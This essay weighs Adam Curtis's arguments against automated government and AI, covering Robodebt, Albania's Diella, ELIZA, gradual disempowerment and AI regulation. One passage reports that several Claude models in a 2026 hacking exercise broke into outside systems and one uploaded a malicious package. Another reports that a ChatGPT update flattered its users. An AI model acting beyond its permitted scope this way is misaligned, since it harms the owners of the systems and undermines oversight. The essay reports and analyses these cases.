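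Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half, when she correctly reports no income. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight. The system averages her earnings over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 a fortnight. It then calculates that the state overpaid her by A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed benefits, and bills her for A$2,275. She owes nothing, but to prove it she has to find payslips that may be years old, because the scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11.

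The scheme affected more than 440,000 people, many of them among the poorest in the country, according to The Independent. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 and found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted that day in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, two of the bodies that should have protected people from the scheme, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post with extracts from the report.

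The government has been paying for the scheme ever since. In a first settlement, it agreed to refund or cancel about A$1.76 billion of debts, and group members received about A$112 million more in 2022. Their lawyers appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence against senior officials. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the terms the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026: A$475 million in extra compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs, and up to A$60 million for administration. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The lawyers expected to make the simpler payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and start individually assessed claims in mid-2028.

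Much of this could come from one of Curtis's films. Officials treated a crude model's results as facts about people's lives and sent them out as debts. It was hard to say who was responsible, because the letters came from a system, the department had designed it, a minister had taken it to cabinet, and the watchdogs had let it run.

But the scheme was proposed as a budget measure to recover money, and nobody involved was trying to create a society that would run itself. The Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, put it forward in 2015. The Commission found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation, a finding he rejects. Ordinary political institutions also undid the scheme, whereas Curtis's films seldom show a court or an inquiry reversing anything.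 In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato by averaging her income, and the larger cases and the inquiry followed.

Dividing by 26 is not AI, and a system with payroll data for each fortnight would not have made this mistake. It could still have made others, and under the same rules claimants would have had to disprove them at their own expense.

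### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, a computer-generated woman in traditional dress, as minister for artificial intelligence. He promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible" (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). Diella had begun in January 2025 as a chatbot with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, and helped people use the government's online services. Bisha sued for €1 million, saying that she had agreed to the chatbot but knew nothing about the minister. The government said her claim had no basis.

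In December 2025 a court put senior officials at the agency that had developed Diella under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and the investigation was still under way in August 2026.

Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind Diella's appointment, and on 8 October 2026 the court refused. It held that it could not review decrees of this kind and that the members lacked standing. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that the court also said the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. In its full reasons, which JavaNews.al's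 *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) summarised in November, the court described Diella as an AI platform and not an official. In the court's view, then, Albania had no AI minister in any legal sense, and the decrees made the prime minister responsible for the platform.

By late 2026 Diella was still mainly an assistant for public services. A new version let people ask for a document in ordinary language, and JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) quotes the avatar's claim of more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents. Rama had promised a great deal in procurement, but there he was still describing plans. 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026) reported in November that he was aiming for a process run entirely through AI. However, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, reports that when he presented a new central purchasing system,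 he said technology would support every step and people would still make the decisions.

In the one favourable assessment, reported by Charter97 (2026), experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with Shehu's report two months later that Diella was technically still a chatbot, with no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Fourteen months after the announcement, Albania had shown that an AI system can help people obtain documents but had not yet tested the claim about corruption.

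### The case for and against machine administration

The best argument for machine administration is that people often do the same work badly. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) collects evidence that judges, doctors and insurance underwriters give widely different answers to the same case. A program can give the same answer to the same case every time, regardless of the time of day or the applicant's surname.

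*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) tested whether an algorithm could improve on judges' decisions about who waits for trial in jail. The researchers trained it on arrest records from New York City. In a simulation, following the algorithm's predictions would have cut missed court dates by up to about a quarter with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to about 42% fewer people with no more missed dates. These figures are less certain than an experiment's would be, because the researchers had to estimate how the people whom judges had jailed would have behaved if released. Even so, anyone who objects to using the algorithm has to explain why the additional people should be jailed.

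The other main argument for AI government concerns corruption. A program has no use for money, and its makers can build it to record what it does. But people still write the tender, supply the data and maintain the software, and any of them can take a bribe. Alfapress, relaying a *New York Times* report on Diella, raises the possibility that someone could program such a minister to ignore certain evidence.

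Consistency also spreads mistakes. An official who misunderstands a rule harms the people whose cases that official handles, while Robodebt's averaging rule repeated its error across the country. But a uniform error is easier to challenge in court, because one ruling on the method can decide thousands of cases. A claimant who suspects that an official dislikes her has a much harder case to prove.

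Opponents of machine administration often worry more about legitimacy than error. In Albania, the legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens, "something no algorithm can be". *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) argues more generally that people should be able to understand and take part in the procedures that govern them, and that a system too complicated to follow shuts them out even when its results are good. A defender can answer that few citizens understand how a tax office reaches its decisions either. But they can vote out the government that runs it, and automation preserves that protection only if an elected person still answers for the machine, as Albania's court insisted.

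Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, is more concerned with whether people can contest a decision. Programmers who translate a statute into code can change it without meaning to, and she reports that more than 900 incorrect rules entered Colorado's benefits system this way. Nobody debated or voted on those rules, and claimants could hardly challenge rules they could not see. Her remedies include proper notice, records of how the system reached each decision, and public testing. She gives reasons to build such systems differently, but they do not rule out using them. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argue that American agencies can use machine learning within existing administrative law, provided that people specify its objectives and keep control of it.

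Curtis objects to such systems because of their goals. In Prospect's *How Adam Curtis gets into your head* (2021), he complains that predictive systems leave people no way "to say where we want to go". Taken literally, this is wrong, because a system that optimises needs a goal and someone has to write it down. Doing so carries the risk that Wiener illustrated with the monkey's paw. Kleinberg and his colleagues could take their goal from New York law, which told judges to consider whether a defendant would come back to court. Few public decisions have a goal that narrow. A welfare office has to weigh the cost of paying someone too much against the harm of demanding money from someone who owes none, and data about claimants cannot settle how much each should count. The Australian government had put the expected savings in its budget before it sent the first letters.

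## Does his argument help in judging AI risk and the regulation of AI?

Curtis has talked about AI mostly in passing. AI comes first in the title of his 2025 interview on the podcast The Rest Is Entertainment, *Adam Curtis on AI, the BBC and Bucks Fizz*, but the segment on where generative AI is heading lasts less than two and a half minutes, according to the podcast's chapter list. His fullest statement on AI is about a computer program from the 1960s, and mainly about the people who used it.

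### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the program ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who drew patients out by reflecting their statements back to them. The program searched a typed sentence for keywords, changed "my" to "your" and "I" to "you", and repeated much of the sentence. In an example from the podcast 99% Invisible, a woman types that her boyfriend says she is depressed, and ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear she is depressed. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

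Curtis included Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA in *HyperNormalisation*. He told The Register that Weizenbaum thought AI "just ridiculous" and wrote ELIZA as a parody, but that everyone loved it because people feel secure when they see themselves reflected. He thought it foreshadowed social networks that connect people with others like themselves. Reviewing the film for The Quietus, Phil Harrison asked whether Curtis comforts his own viewers in the same way.

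The parody story is doubtful. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues from the title of Weizenbaum's 1966 paper and a recently discovered manuscript that Weizenbaum was building a platform for research into conversation between people and machines. Curtis did not invent the idea that ELIZA caricatured a therapist, which comes from Weizenbaum's own later account. But Shrager's version fits Curtis's argument better. In 1962 Weizenbaum had described a simple strategy for the board game gomoku that kept up a "wonderful illusion of spontaneity". If he built ELIZA to study how readily people supply the understanding that a program lacks, then his secretary's request was a finding of that research.

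Weizenbaum also drew a larger conclusion than Curtis does. Bassett (2021), in *Anti-computing*, describes Weizenbaum's shock that some professional therapists welcomed ELIZA, and that people credited it with far more than it could do. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he objected that people were coming to see real human conflicts as "failures of communication" that technicians could fix by handling information better. Curtis made nearly the same complaint about managerialism 35 years later, in his 2011 series. Weizenbaum did not believe that computers could imitate people in every respect, but he said the question of their proper place would be just as urgent if they could. Better machines therefore don't weaken his argument, though they do weaken some of Curtis's.

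### Is AI a projection?

In the 2016 interview Curtis also said that "a lot of AI is an imaginative projection onto machines". He later talked more about what the machines do with old data, and in 2018 he said they could not "imagine a future for you". Frieze's *Mezzanine XXI* quotes his description of the show he made with the band Massive Attack in 2019, about a world "enclosed by machines that read our data and predict our every move". According to Exclaim!, the show ended with an on-screen instruction to "start imagining the future". Robert Del Naja of the band, who wanted to use neural networks in the visuals, told Bulut (2019), in *Robert Del Naja on the technological world of Massive Attack*, that Curtis was sceptical and that their conversations had stopped him believing AI was magic.

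Curtis claims here that people imagine a mind in the machine and that the machine can only repeat the past. The first claim has held up well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered its users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People liked hearing that they were right, so the feedback produced more flattery. ELIZA also reflected users back to themselves, but it had no such feedback to strengthen the effect. That October the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of some 800 million people, showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

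Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans made the claim more carefully in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They think it is a mistake to treat large models mainly as intelligent agents. A market condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into a price, and a bureaucracy condenses millions of lives into categories on a form. A large model similarly condenses what people have written and drawn into something others can use. Each of these technologies loses detail, and people have fought over who gains from each. On this view, the useful questions about AI are the ones people ask about markets and bureaucracies, and Curtis would like people to focus on those questions too.

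Muldowney and Bender (2026) go further in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, dismissing *The AI Doc*, a film about AI risk for which Bender gave an interview, as "hype of the doomer-booster variety". Predictions of extinction and of paradise do both make the product seem more impressive, but an AI system can do something alarming this year even if the company that makes it exaggerates what it will do in ten years.

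Several Claude models broke into real computer systems in 2026. Anthropic, the company that makes them, described four cases that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its staff had given the models hacking exercises and told them they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into outside systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. The intrusions affected the systems' owners whether or not anyone believed the models had minds. These cases count less against Farrell and his co-authors' comparison than against Curtis's remark, because a company is also a social technology and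 can also break into computer systems.

Curtis's second claim, that the machines replay the past, is now wrong about mathematics, because AI systems have produced proofs that nobody had before. In November 2026 alone, they settled several problems that had long been open. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the researcher Sophie Huiberts wrote that OpenAI had released AI solutions to what she calls the two big open problems in optimization. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, Scott Aaronson reported an AI proof of a conjecture about quantum computing that bears his name, and said that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

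They do not settle much about predicting people, though, because mathematical work is unusually easy to check. A proof-checking program such as Lean, which passed the Hirsch result, tests by fixed rules whether each line follows from earlier ones, whoever wrote it. An AI system can therefore try thousands of new routes and keep one that works. It can start from old proofs, but they do not determine what is true. Unlike people, who may react to a prediction, a theorem also does not change while the machine works on it.

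A bank that wants to know whether a 22-year-old will repay a loan has no such checker. It has other borrowers' repayment records, and it will learn the answer in several years, if at all. Suppose it stops lending to people under 25 because too many earlier borrowers of that age defaulted. It then collects no new repayment records for that age group, so even a better model would have no data with which to correct the first one. The refusal may also change the applicant's life, for instance by preventing her from opening the shop whose income would have repaid the loan. The bank could lend to some young people anyway to learn whether they repay, but someone has to decide that the information is worth the losses. Curtis's "ghost of your own past" is still a fair description of this case.

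Curtis's point about the future also partly holds. The AI systems answered questions that mathematicians had chosen years before. No one has posed the question of what Britain should be like in 2050 as a mathematical conjecture, and the proof checker Lean could not verify an answer to it.

### Amodei's future

Curtis's claim that nobody in power has a picture of a different future is hard to maintain about the AI industry, which has many such pictures. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, whose title comes from the same Brautigan poem that Curtis had used ironically.

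Amodei imagines AI that is better than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and runs in millions of copies, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That would mean preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminating most cancer and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He also hopes for better treatment of mental illness and very fast growth in poor countries. He discusses what would slow even this AI down, including experiments that can't be rushed, missing data, and people who don't want the results.

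Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy by itself, so he wants a coalition of democracies to secure the supply of advanced chips, deny them to adversaries and build a military lead. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for support. He writes that, if this goes well, it could lead to an "eternal 1991", invoking Francis Fukuyama's argument that liberal democracy might be the final form of government. But Curtis told Prospect that the Soviet collapse of that year ended a great age of attempts to change the world through politics, and that "we have been foundering ever since".

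So Amodei's essay imagines a transformed human body in a political order that no longer changes and only needs maintaining. Curtis's argument helps us notice this contrast, though the essay isn't an example of the Californian Ideology, because Amodei gives governments a large role. He is less complacent about the economy. He concedes that the present arrangement may stop making sense once AI can do most work, suggests a large basic income as part of the answer, and leaves the rest to a wider public debate. By the time AI can do most work, however, the public might have less bargaining power.

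### Losing the means to refuse

This is the worry behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues published in January 2025. Their argument does not depend on an AI system rebelling. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who can withhold their money or work.

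Then AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, one task at a time. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that holds back fears falling behind its rivals, so each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. As people do a smaller share of the work, ignoring them has fewer consequences. A government that draws its revenue from automated companies has less reason to keep the population educated or content, and one with automated police need not worry that they will refuse an order. Companies with growing wealth can press for laws that suit them, and AI-made culture can help people get used to the result, so losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in others. Eventually people may be unable to recover their influence, even though no machine seized it.

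Curtis and *Gradual Disempowerment* both describe people as helpless parts of a larger system, but for different reasons. At a talk in Berlin in 2015, according to Huck's *Five things we learned from Adam Curtis in Berlin*, Curtis described people as "software in a machine" that analyses the past to predict what comes next. But in his account people are helpless largely because they believe they are, and he told Niemi in 2021 that fear of manipulation by social media had become hysteria. A new story could in principle free them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people could fully understand their position, have an inspiring leader and an excellent programme, and still lose, because people whom nobody employs cannot stop anything by striking.

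Curtis's own account of history supplies what his argument is missing. In *Adam Curtis Interview on 'Shifty'* (2025), he says that factories ruthlessly exploited millions of people but also put them in one place, where they discovered their collective power, and that trade unions and socialism came out of this. He told The Quietus something similar about coal, which he called one of the routes of working-class power. In both cases, workers had power because they were needed as well as because they were together. If he is right about coal, he has more reason to fear AI than his remarks about projection suggest, because AI could reduce the need for workers, and a vision of a better society would have to arrive while its supporters could still exert power by stopping work.

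The obvious objection is that people can have power without being useful. Pensioners do not work, yet few groups have more influence in a democracy. They vote, they own property, and courts enforce their claims. People might also own the AI systems, and a system that served its user's interests would warn her that she was losing power. Kulveit and his colleagues can answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on everyone else, and that courts protect property only as long as someone with the force to protect it wants to. Both sides are extrapolating, since every society so far has depended on its people. The closest comparison is states that live on oil revenue. Many of them are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, is responsive.

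### Tests, thresholds and company codes

AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company rules that direct how AI is built and used, relies heavily on the kind of instrument Curtis dislikes. Companies run evaluations to test whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. They set thresholds, the results at which they promise to add safeguards or hold a model back. They also write codes of conduct for their models. Microsoft published a draft code in September 2026 that ranks human control above capability and requires models to accept shutdown, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*.

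In the *Shifty* interview, Curtis said that "what the target culture cannot deal with is power", and pointed out that people in charge can game a target. He was not talking about AI, but his point readily applies to an AI company, which has an unusually good chance to game a target when it writes the threshold, runs the test and marks the result. He also told The Quietus that the climate movement had settled on a narrow technocratic aim, holding the planet's temperature stable, and was ignoring power. An AI risk threshold can have the same flaw, because it sets how much danger is tolerable but leaves out who is building the technology, who will profit and who agreed to bear the risk. So can alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, since developers and users may intend different things and everyone else may object to both.

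But the charge of managerialism assumes that the powerful want everything to stay as it is, and the leading AI companies are trying to change the world about as fast as they can raise the money. Their thresholds slow that change, if only weakly, so it is odd to criticize them for preserving the existing order. Curtis's description does fit the habit of treating the direction of AI development as settled and discussing only how safely to proceed.

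In 2026 the habit of seeing oneself as a passive component of a system began to break down, at least in the United States. In October the polling centre AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of American adults held that view, with majorities in both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* includes a September poll by Quinnipiac in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People who see themselves as passive components do not usually tell pollsters that the system should slow down. Curtis could fairly reply that Occupy also had wide public sympathy but changed little, and that asking for slower development adjusts the system without proposing an alternative to it.

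Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared three larger proposals that were before Congress by early December, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. These bills are full of tests and thresholds, but elected politicians would decide who sets them and what happens when a model fails, and voters could punish those politicians for deciding badly.

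The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Curtis has a good argument for this, though it predates such models. He complained to The Register in 2016 that technology companies escape responsibility by calling themselves disruptive, and compared them to hotel owners who say that the manager shot the guest but they only built the hotel. After the break-ins of 2026 it was easy to talk about what Claude had done, although people at Anthropic had set up the exercise and left the connection open.

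The talks between the United States and China were less open. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China wants to keep AI "always under human control". The talks were certainly political, but the two leaders held them in private, and neither explained what purpose the AI subject to these guardrails would serve. Curtis had said in the Prospect interview that China and the West both "offer no idea of the future".

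### The case for technical control

Tristan Harris, a campaigner who appears in *The AI Doc*, has a theory of how such talks could succeed. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) quotes him on the race between companies and countries, which he thinks will change once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs the fear of losing to a rival. We can test this theory with a simple example of two countries. Each scores 4 if it races while the other holds back, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Racing is better whatever the other country does, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0.

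If fear of a shared disaster takes 2 points off every outcome in which anyone races, racing alone falls to 2, which is worse than the 3 for joint restraint. A country that expects the other to hold back will then do the same. But if it expects the other to race, it will race too, because −1 is better than −2. Fear therefore makes an agreement possible, but keeping it is still risky because the other country might race. Each side also needs to know what the other is doing, by counting chips, inspecting data centres and testing models.

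Safety researchers could say much the same to Curtis about domestic politics. A law against releasing models that help people make biological weapons depends on a reliable test for whether a model does so. A minister can order a company to switch a system off, but the order works only if the system has been built so that it will switch off. Holding an election would not have uncovered the misconfiguration in Anthropic's exercises. Safety researchers can accept that tests cannot replace an argument about what AI is for, and still point out that whoever wins that argument will want the machines to do what they decided.

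Curtis knows this problem from his own work. The last part of *Pandora's Box* describes how scientists in America and the Soviet Union came to build dozens of potentially dangerous nuclear plants while businessmen and politicians pressed for cheap energy. Engineers had to find out whether a containment building would hold a melted core, but they did not get to decide whether companies would sell the reactors before then.
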